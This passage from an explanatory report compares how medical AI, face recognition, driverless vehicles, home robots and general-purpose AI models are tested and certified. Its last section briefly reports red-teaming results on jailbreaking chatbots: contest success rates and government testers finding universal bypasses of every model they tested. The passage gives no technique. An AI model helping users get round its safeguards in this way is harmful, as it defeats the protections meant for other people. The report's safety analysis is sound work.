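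The 510(k) route can include a proper trial. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that EyeArt, a rival to IDx-DR, obtained its clearance in 2020 with a pivotal trial. The FDA can demand strong evidence for a type of product, but for most types it has accepted weaker evidence.

### What happened after launch

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so the company's tests predicted performance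 well on this metric.

However, when Wong and colleagues set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The alarm threshold for this setting was a risk score of 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another. A cut-off that passed a test in one hospital could therefore miss many patients or give staff too many alarms in another.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases the model caught there falls from 60% to 42%. There would have been little time to warn anyone about these patients, but buyers should still know that the advertised accuracy excludes them.

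The first version did much worse. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and sold the model without an independent pre-market trial like the one for IDx-DR. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using this version in August 2025.

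*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for the area under the curve of five of its models with the combined figures from outside studies.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
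| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

Every model scored lower in outside studies than in the company's own test, but not always because the company's test was poor. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart because so many of them are seriously ill. The third, with more than 215,000 older adults, found 0.82. Results also differed widely between hospitals, which the averages don't show. For the deterioration model, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

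Products that detect bleeding in the brain show a smaller drop in performance. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reports that sensitivity was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. A product that found 95% of bleeds in a test would find about 88% in a hospital.

### Recalls

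Recall data cover many more products than these studies do. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, many of them more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. However, *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that recalls are less common overall for AI devices than for other devices.

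Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical testing as for devices with it. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap before adjusting for other differences between devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated that the chance of recall within a year was 4.9% if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

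Recalls are also a poor measure of how accurate the AI is. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable, for example, even though its AI works correctly. And manufacturers may never recall a program that misses one tumour in five, because nobody connects the missed tumours with the program.

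### Why results change

A medical AI may do worse in clinics than in pre-market tests because the patients or images differ from those in the test. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024) describes a tool for diabetic eye disease that Google trained on high-quality photographs. It did worse on images from real clinics with dirty lenses, poor lighting and inexperienced operators. Makers can reduce this problem, called distribution shift, by testing in ordinary clinics from the start.

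A clinic may also use the product differently, as the Karlsburg hospital did when it ruled out eye drops and repeat photographs. Ren and colleagues found that reports of problems with how staff used a device were among the strongest warning signs of a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. Retraining the model won't solve this kind of problem if staff need better instructions or more time.

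Software updates can change the results in either direction. Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions of the sepsis model fairly because the hospitals kept the old one running in the background. The new version was better in all four health systems. However, each system had also adjusted the new model to its own past patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new design rather than local adjustment.

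Sometimes accuracy appears to fall only because the original figure was too high. The first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well on past records by reflecting those suspicions, yet give doctors little useful warning.

When a product is much less accurate than advertised, a hospital can often find the cause with a few checks. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases to see the effect of an update. If the version hasn't changed, the hospital can compare its patients and image quality with those in the original test, and watch how staff use the product. If everything matches, the original test was probably weak.

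### How far does a pass predict clinical results?

A pass is a reasonable guide to a product's accuracy in clinics if the trial took place in ordinary clinics, used the final version and counted the patients who got no result. IDx-DR's sensitivity in the Dutch study, under the more favourable grading standard, was within a few points of the US result. A pass on stored data, or a figure from the maker's own sites, is a much weaker guide. The evidence doesn't allow a general estimate of how much accuracy falls in clinics, because researchers chose which products to study and may have picked those that were widely used or already under suspicion.

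A pass is much weaker evidence about patients' health. Suppose 100 people with diabetic eye disease visit a clinic that works like the Karlsburg hospital. About 63 get a result, and at the sensitivity measured in the US trial, the software detects the disease in 55 of them. With the software's accuracy unchanged, the number of remaining cases found depends on what the clinic does when there is no result. If it refers everyone without a result to a specialist, it finds most of the remaining cases, but the specialist has many more people to examine. If it sends them home, it misses nearly half of the people with the disease.

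A less accurate product can still help patients. Alhasan and colleagues report that the time from arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes after hospitals introduced AI for detecting brain bleeds, despite the loss of sensitivity. Other changes in the hospitals may have contributed, and faster decisions don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Only trials that follow patients can show whether the AI helps them, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found just three authorised devices with trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

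Makers can reply that trials of this kind are slow and expensive, and that a test for eye disease isn't at fault if patients don't turn up for treatment. This is a good argument against requiring an outcome trial for every device, but it is weaker for products such as sepsis alarms, whose whole purpose is to change what doctors do.

### Locked, updated and self-adapting systems

A locked system always gives the same output for the same input. IDx-DR was locked during its trial, so the result applies to one specific product. An updated system is locked between releases, but the maker periodically replaces it with a new version. A self-adapting system keeps learning from the cases it processes, so it may give different outputs for the same image in March and in June.

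The sepsis model doesn't fully fit any of these categories because each health system adjusted the second version to its own patients before switching it on. The four health systems were in effect using four different models under one name. A single pre-market test could have covered the adjustment procedure but not all four models, so each health system would still have needed to test its own.

Locking a product makes its test results easier to interpret, but it doesn't keep the product accurate. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* warns heart specialists that new equipment, different patients or changes in medical practice can all make a cleared product less accurate over time. A rule that forbade updates would keep the product the same as the version tested, but it would harm patients by preventing developers from correcting that decline.

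### Change control plans

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the FDA, which is a heavy burden for software that could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

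- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change.
- **Modification protocol:** which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve and how it will release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device stays within its intended use. For example, the maker of an eye-disease detector could plan to support a second camera. It would specify in advance how many patients to photograph with that camera and what sensitivity and specificity the software must reach. If the software fell short, the maker could not release the update under the plan. Adding glaucoma, a different disease, to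 what the software detects would need a new application.

The protocol's pass mark matters. If the maker reuses the IDx-DR trial's formal test, it only has to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. An update that detected 82% of 200 people with the disease would pass, even if the version it replaced had detected 87%. A better protocol would run both versions on the same new cases and limit how much worse the update may perform. The maker should also have to report failed attempts.

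A plan can in principle cover changes that a device makes automatically. Such changes are harder to test, because the manufacturer has to show that the learning process will keep producing acceptable versions from data that doesn't exist yet. The EU AI Act's data quality requirements also apply to the data that such a device learns from in use (Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid, 2026, *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias*).

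### Monitoring after the sale

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Doctors and patients can also report problems. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. It can also order follow-up studies of some devices, but makers of AI devices have no general duty to keep measuring accuracy in clinics. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not yet settled on a method.

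Injury reports work best when a failure is obvious. If software fails to detect a patient's eye disease, the patient goes home reassured, and when their sight later gets worse, people may not suspect the software. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for all 903 devices in their study. For 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, they found no matching report or notice. The search may have missed reports that used a different product name, but the databases evidently don't provide reliable early warning.

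Checking a random sample of results would work better. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people the software cleared (4.3%) had the disease. A group of clinics with similar patients could send 300 cleared patients a year to a specialist and expect to find about 13 errors. If the specialist found 26, something would probably have changed. The clinics would have to pay for 300 extra examinations, but these would cost far less than a new trial and would catch errors that patients don't notice.

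Manufacturers would have a stronger reason to pay for such checks if they were liable for missed diagnoses. The maker of IDx-DR accepts this liability in its contracts, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the arrangement as exceptional.

### An international benchmarking service

In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, set up a focus group on AI for health. One of its main aims was an independent benchmarking service. Experts would collect test cases for each medical task and keep them secret, developers would submit their systems, and the service would score every system on the same cases. This would have given countries without a strong regulator a way to check developers' claims.

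The focus group set up more than 20 topic groups, on subjects ranging from eye disease to snakebites. Each group described how to benchmark AI for its subject. Some also built prototypes, but these don't seem to have become a service that regulators or hospitals routinely use. The focus group also contributed to WHO guidance on regulating medical AI. It finished its work in 2023, and its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, has a wider remit that includes policy advice and training.

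Symptom checkers, the subject of one of the topic groups, show why this is difficult. These apps ask about a person's symptoms and suggest possible causes and where to seek help. *Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers usually test them with short written cases, but that many details of the method remain unsettled. Some studies let family doctors decide the right answer, while others also include nurses, paramedics or pharmacists. When the experts disagree, one study may take the majority view and another the most cautious one. The apps' answers are also hard to compare, because one may advise seeing a doctor "within 1 day" where another offers only "within 6 hours" or "within 48 hours".

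There was no agreed pass mark either, and most of these apps reached the European market on the developer's own declaration. Painter and colleagues called for a common standard and an independent body to test the apps. This was four years after the focus group began, so its work had evidently not met these needs.

A shared service would be easier to build for products that read images, because experts agree on the right answer more often. It would need money for new cases every year, and hospitals willing to supply them under many privacy laws. Even then, it would only test what the software does with a finished image, so IDx-DR could have ranked first even though it gave no result for a third of the patients in Karlsburg.

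## How are face recognition systems, automated vehicles and robots tested and approved?

A regulator or notified body must accept the evidence for most medical AI before it goes on sale. Face recognition software has a better test than most medical AI, but developers usually don't have to pass it. Driverless vehicles in Europe need official approval, but the rules let manufacturers decide most of what counts as safe enough. Home robots have no shared test of how well their AI works, and manufacturers can often approve their own products.

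### NIST's face recognition tests

Face recognition software has two main uses. Verification compares a face with one stored photo, as a passport gate does. Identification searches a database for a face, as the police do with mugshots. Since 2017, NIST has let developers submit verification software for testing at any time, and it opened a test of identification software in February 2018, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

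Developers send NIST a software library built to NIST's interface specification, and NIST runs it on its own computers. For a 2019 report on face identification, NIST used 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people, along with smaller sets of webcam images, side views and press photos. Developers have no access to these images. NIST also makes developers wait several months between submissions, which limits how much they can learn from repeated attempts.

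NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition software, notes that the verification test now covers six scenarios, with images including visa photos, mugshots and pictures from border crossings. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* explains that NIST split the programme in two in 2023. One part tests recognition, and the other tests software that analyses face images in other ways.

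NIST tests face recognition software, not whole products. A passport gate with a badly placed camera could perform poorly even with the top-ranked software, and a company can sell a different version from the one it submitted. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) also includes a disclaimer that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement.

### False matches and false non-matches

The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that the software rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The table gives invented figures for a passport gate that 50,000 honest travellers use every day.

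| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Honest travellers rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 250 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 500 |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% | 2,000 |

A developer could make either error rate look excellent by advertising it on its own. To compare products fairly, a tester has to hold the false match rate constant and see which product rejects the fewest genuine pairs. Even then, a low false match rate can be misleading, because a real impostor will try to find the passport of someone who looks similar.

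Identification is harder because every photo in the database is another chance of a false match. If *f* is the false match rate for one comparison and the database holds *N* photos, the chance of at least one false match for a person who isn't in the database is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 10,000 photos has a 9.5% chance of producing a false match. A search of a million photos would produce ten on average. Software that is safe enough to unlock a phone could therefore lead police to suspect ten innocent people in a search of that size.

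### Differences between demographic groups

In December 2019 NIST published a report on how the error rates of nearly 200 algorithms vary with sex, age and origin (NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*). In verification, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data was part of the cause. Women had more false matches than men. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three.

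An average would hide these differences. Testing on random pairs of people also makes the software look safer than it is, because it can easily tell a young Polish man from an elderly Kenyan woman. Comparing people of the same sex, age group and origin is a harder and more realistic test.

However, the report found that some of the most accurate identification algorithms had similar false match rates for all the groups tested. NIST now reports differences between groups as part of its continuing tests, so buyers can look for software with small differences.

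However, older software can remain in use for years. In December 2025 the UK published a test by its National Physical Laboratory of the software that police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing. NIST had published its findings six years before the UK test was published, but this didn't oblige anyone to stop using a product.

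### Who sets the pass mark?

NIST's tests have no pass mark, so buyers, lawmakers and industry schemes set their own. A 2022 Virginia law lets police use only software that found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and performed similarly across demographic groups. The law doesn't limit false matches, even though these lead police to innocent people. A developer could reach 98% more easily by lowering the threshold for a match, which would increase false matches.

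NIST does set a limit in its other role of writing rules for logging in to US government services. Its 2017 guidelines required a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or better for face and fingerprint checks, and the 2025 edition tightened this to 1 in 10,000.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, issues its own certificates for biometric products, which accredited laboratories test. The first version of its requirements allowed at most one false match in 10,000 and three false rejections in 100. For each error rate, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval had to be within the limit.

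A laboratory needed at least 245 people for the test. Comparing each person with every other gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If no pair produced a false match, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the false match rate of almost exactly 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But the pairs aren't independent, since each person appears in 244 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A newer FIDO certificate covers software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and includes a check for bias. For these tests, laboratories use ISO/IEC 19795, a series of standards on measuring biometric performance, and ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers attempts to fool a system with a photo or mask. A part of ISO/IEC 19795 published in 2024 covers differences between demographic groups. These standards define how to measure errors but not how many are acceptable, much like the test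 methods for rescue robots.

### Approving a driverless vehicle in the EU

In the EU and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval, which means an authority assesses one example of a vehicle type before the maker can sell others like it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended this system to the software of driverless vehicles that operate in a set area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Under the original text, the authority relies on an audit, a review of the maker's safety argument and physical tests.

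The audit covers the maker's safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to design, test, update and monitor its vehicles. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can withdraw the certificate sooner if it finds serious failings that the maker doesn't fix immediately.

The maker must also explain in writing why the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in its operating domain. Engineers call this structured explanation a safety case. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For example, the maker of a shuttle bus might claim that it stops for people who step out from behind parked cars. The evidence could be 200 runs on a test track and 100,000 in a simulator. The argument would explain why those runs are similar enough to the streets where the shuttle will operate. An assessor could accept every test result but reject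 the argument because all the dummies on the track were adult-sized.

A safety case can include evidence that no single test provides, but its author wants the product approved. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assessor of a driverless car therefore needs to look for flaws in the maker's argument, but the EU rules require only spot checks of that argument.

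### Tests on track and road

The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which don't depend on the maker's argument. Simulations cannot replace them. The maker knows the types of scenario in advance, but the authority chooses the details, such as the vehicle's speed, the curve of the lane and the position of an obstacle. This gives some of the protection of a sealed test set, because engineers can't tune the software to the exact test.

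Some of the scenarios have numerical limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow down by at least 20 km/h before the impact. In a test for false alarms, the vehicle must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover.

When another vehicle cuts in front, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than:

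*v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the vehicle's strongest braking (6 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time it then takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The vehicle must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in more than about 27 metres ahead. A shuttle with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so its limit is 3.63 seconds. The limits apply only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

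The authority also simulates faults in individual components, for instance by feeding a false signal to a control unit, and checks that the vehicle responds safely.

The maker sets its own acceptance criteria for the overall level of risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful drivers. A footnote gives one death in ten million hours of operation as a possible limit. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a death, or about 3.4 years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. Authorities therefore have to rely on safety cases before launch and on monitoring afterwards, as the RAND mileage calculation also shows.

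### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations on automated driving. They take two forms because countries belong to two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan. It is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to adopt.

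Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the 1958 agreement has 62 members and that those who voted in June agreed unanimously. Blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, so it will probably take effect around the end of January 2027.

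Like the EU rules, the UN regulations require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring after launch. They also cover cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on motorways, and hand control back to a person when those conditions end. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver.

The regulations don't define this driver with a number. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft had no quantitative performance requirements. A UN meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, safety cases and monitoring. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and the guidance doesn't presume that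 any one approach is better (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

One maker could compare its automated car with a computer model of an alert driver, while another could use average crash rates. The second standard is much easier to meet because average crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of road deaths in the United States. A car that was 10% safer than the average might still be worse than a careful driver.

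As with general standards, no single number would suit every use, but regulators could require every maker to publish the crash rate it expects and how uncertain that estimate is. Researchers could then check the prediction after launch.

Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that experts were already discussing changes to the regulation in October 2026. The UK found that some of its requirements had no instructions for assessing them. Japan wants to consider whether cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need special rules, since it is hard to find out why such a model made a mistake. Canada and several European countries want clearer rules for handing control back to the driver, such as requiring the car to keep control until the driver is ready to take over. The motoring federation FIA points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*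 that showing a car can drive itself doesn't show that ordinary drivers will know how to use it safely.

### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall if something is wrong. These standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems. But as of May 2026, no federal safety rule covered the automated driving itself, so a company could correctly certify a robotaxi without any federal official testing how it drives.

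States fill part of this gap. California requires a permit for driverless cars on public roads, and in October 2023 it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her. The state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. It is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and safety management. The public can comment until July 2027.

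NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting a new regulation, but can decline if they give written reasons. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own law. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case.

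### What driverless fleets have shown so far

The American approach has exposed the public to cars that no federal authority approved, but it has produced the best evidence on how safe they are. Waymo's figures from ordinary streets show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

Insurance claims give a similar result. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with the 26 it would expect from human drivers. Even with so few claims, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The count leaves out many crashes that other drivers caused, because claims depend on who was at fault.

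Cars with low crash rates can still behave dangerously in specific situations. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A track test with a stopped school bus could have revealed this before launch, whereas crash statistics might not have revealed it until a car hit a child. The statistics also cover only Waymo's cars in the cities where they drive, so a rival with different sensors and software can't rely on them.

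Monitoring near misses can reveal problems sooner. A European Commission presentation from October 2026 reports a test of possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883. The result is promising, but driverless cars may crash in situations that human drivers handle easily, so regulators should check the warning signs on driverless fleets before relying on them.

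### ISO 13482 and personal care robots

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, is the main safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots (which might fetch a drink), physical assistant robots (such as a frame that helps someone walk) and robots that carry people. The maker has to identify the hazards, then remove them through the design where possible. If a robot arm could trap a finger, the maker might widen the gap, add a sensor that stops the arm or, as a last resort, warn the user.

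ISO/TR 23482-1 (2020), a companion report to ISO 13482, describes test methods for properties such as stability, contact force and the response to obstacles. The maker uses its own risk assessment to choose the tests and their settings. ISO 13482 covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions, but it doesn't set a general limit on how often a robot may make such decisions. A robot that brings medicine could stop safely whenever it touches someone and still sometimes bring the wrong bottle.

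Certifiers issue certificates for this standard. In 2014 a Japanese certifier approved Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair. Certification suited this machine, which has a few predictable movements, better than it would suit an autonomous robot.

ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots in homes and businesses. BSI says these robots need safety requirements because they interact closely with people and come into physical contact with them. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, but iTeh Standards' *Robotics* still listed it as unpublished in June 2026.

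### The gap in private homes

The lack of oversight that Winfield and Studley found in private homes extends to accidents. If a robot injures someone in a British care home, the workplace safety regulator can investigate. If the same robot injures someone at home, no agency is responsible for finding out what happened or how to prevent it happening again. By contrast, British drone users have to register and pass a theory test, even if they fly only for fun.

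The finding is right about accidents but too strong about sales, because EU law already requires makers of machinery to assess its risks and add a CE mark before selling it, including for home use. Since December 2024, EU product safety rules have also required companies to report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously injures someone. Home robots still usually lack an independent check before sale and a specialist investigator after an accident.

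The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027, partly closes the first gap. A notified body will have to assess machinery that uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as stopping before it hits a child. But makers may argue that this doesn't cover a model they train in advance and then lock. The regulation also leaves out many household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment instead. The maker of a larger robot that does housework might try to claim the same exemption.

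The revised ISO 13482 could help makers show that they comply, since Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* links the European draft to both the old directive and the new regulation. Neither the standard nor the regulation creates a body to investigate accidents at home.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots make the problem more urgent. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. Most machines become safe when someone presses the emergency stop and cuts the power. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall on a child. It may be safer for the robot to sit down first, but that takes time, and the fault may be in the part that controls its legs.

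In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A factory can train its staff and keep people away from a humanoid, but a family with a toddler can't. A study group of the engineering association IEEE also published a plan in 2025 for future standards on how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and make their contact with people safe. This work may eventually lead to good tests for home robots, but it hasn't yet.

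### Comparing the three sectors

| | Face recognition | Driverless vehicles under UN and EU rules | Home robots in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the test | NIST, with sealed images | The approval authority chooses the details of the physical tests | Usually the maker |
| Who sets the pass mark | Buyers, some laws and schemes such as FIDO's | The rules for some scenarios, the maker for overall risk | Mostly the maker, with help from ISO 13482 |
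| Who issues the approval | No single body, though FIDO certifies some products | A national approval authority | Usually the maker, sometimes with a notified body |
| What happens after the sale | NIST tests new versions if developers submit them | The maker monitors and reports, and the authority can withdraw approval | The maker reports serious accidents, and authorities can order recalls |

NIST's method would be hard to copy for vehicles. Every face recognition program can read the same photo, but carmakers use different cameras, radars and laser sensors in different positions, so a recording from one car is of little use for testing another. A recording also doesn't change when the car brakes or swerves. Authorities therefore need physical tests or a simulator, and a simulator would have to reproduce each maker's sensors accurately.

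Tests for home robots could be modelled on NIST's rescue robot tests instead. A laboratory could build a small flat with rugs, stairs, a pet-sized obstacle and a toddler-sized dummy, then rearrange it before each run so that makers couldn't train their robots for one layout. If robots were allowed to hit the dummy in at most 1% of runs, the shortest possible test would again be 299 runs without a collision. That might take a few weeks, which is a reasonable delay for a machine that will work next to children for years.

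## Can general-purpose AI models be certified by benchmark?

A laboratory can furnish a flat to test a home robot because it knows where the robot will work. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose. The same model might draft a contract, translate a leaflet and run commands on a company's servers, so it has no operating domain from which a tester could draw random cases. Benchmarks can still measure parts of what the model does, and several organisations use them to grade models or decide on their release, but a buyer cannot learn from these results how often the model will fail in the buyer's own use.

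### Typical prompts and determined users

Nessler and colleagues don't rule out certifying chatbots. A tester could collect a random sample of the first prompts that people typically type and count the answers that are wrong or discriminatory. If at most 1% of answers are allowed to be bad, the shortest test is again 299 prompts without a bad answer. A certificate based on this test would cover first answers to typical prompts, but not the rest of the conversation.

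An AI model that reads X-rays gets its input from a patient's body, whereas a chatbot's users write the input themselves and can rewrite it until they get the output they want. Nessler and colleagues describe this rewriting as a directed search through everything the model could produce. The search works like an attack even if the user means no harm, and the failure rate on random prompts doesn't predict whether the search will succeed.

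The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded in the November 2026 contest. Only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. But if attempts were independent, someone who kept trying would have a 50% chance of success after about 230 attempts and a 95% chance after about 1,000. A skilled attacker learns from each failure and would probably need fewer.

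The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found a way to bypass every system they tested. Once one person has found a universal jailbreak, they can publish it for others to use in seconds.

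Nessler and colleagues propose a narrower requirement, that a chatbot shouldn't produce unethical content when the user hasn't asked for it. Random prompts can test this. The requirement would protect ordinary users but wouldn't stop someone from getting help with a weapon. The proposal also dates from 2023, when most people used these models for conversation. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may take hundreds of steps after the first prompt, so its first answer is a small part of what it does.

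### COMPL-AI

The EU AI Act requires qualities such as robustness and fairness but does not specify how to measure them in a language model. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's six ethical principles into technical requirements and matched these with existing benchmarks. For the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, the model must deny being human in 74 yes-or-no scenarios, some of them misleading. One robustness test adds spelling mistakes to the questions in a general knowledge benchmark, or rewords them, and measures how much the model's score changes.

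Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and these scores are combined using simple averages. The 12 tested models scored between 0.72 and 0.84 overall. The table shows three of these models.

| Area | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
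| Well-being | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Mistral-7B scored less than half as high as GPT-4 Turbo on robustness and safety, but its overall score is only 0.12 lower. Guldimann and colleagues weight everything equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. However, the lack of a ranking doesn't allow a provider to make up for failing one requirement by doing well on the rest.

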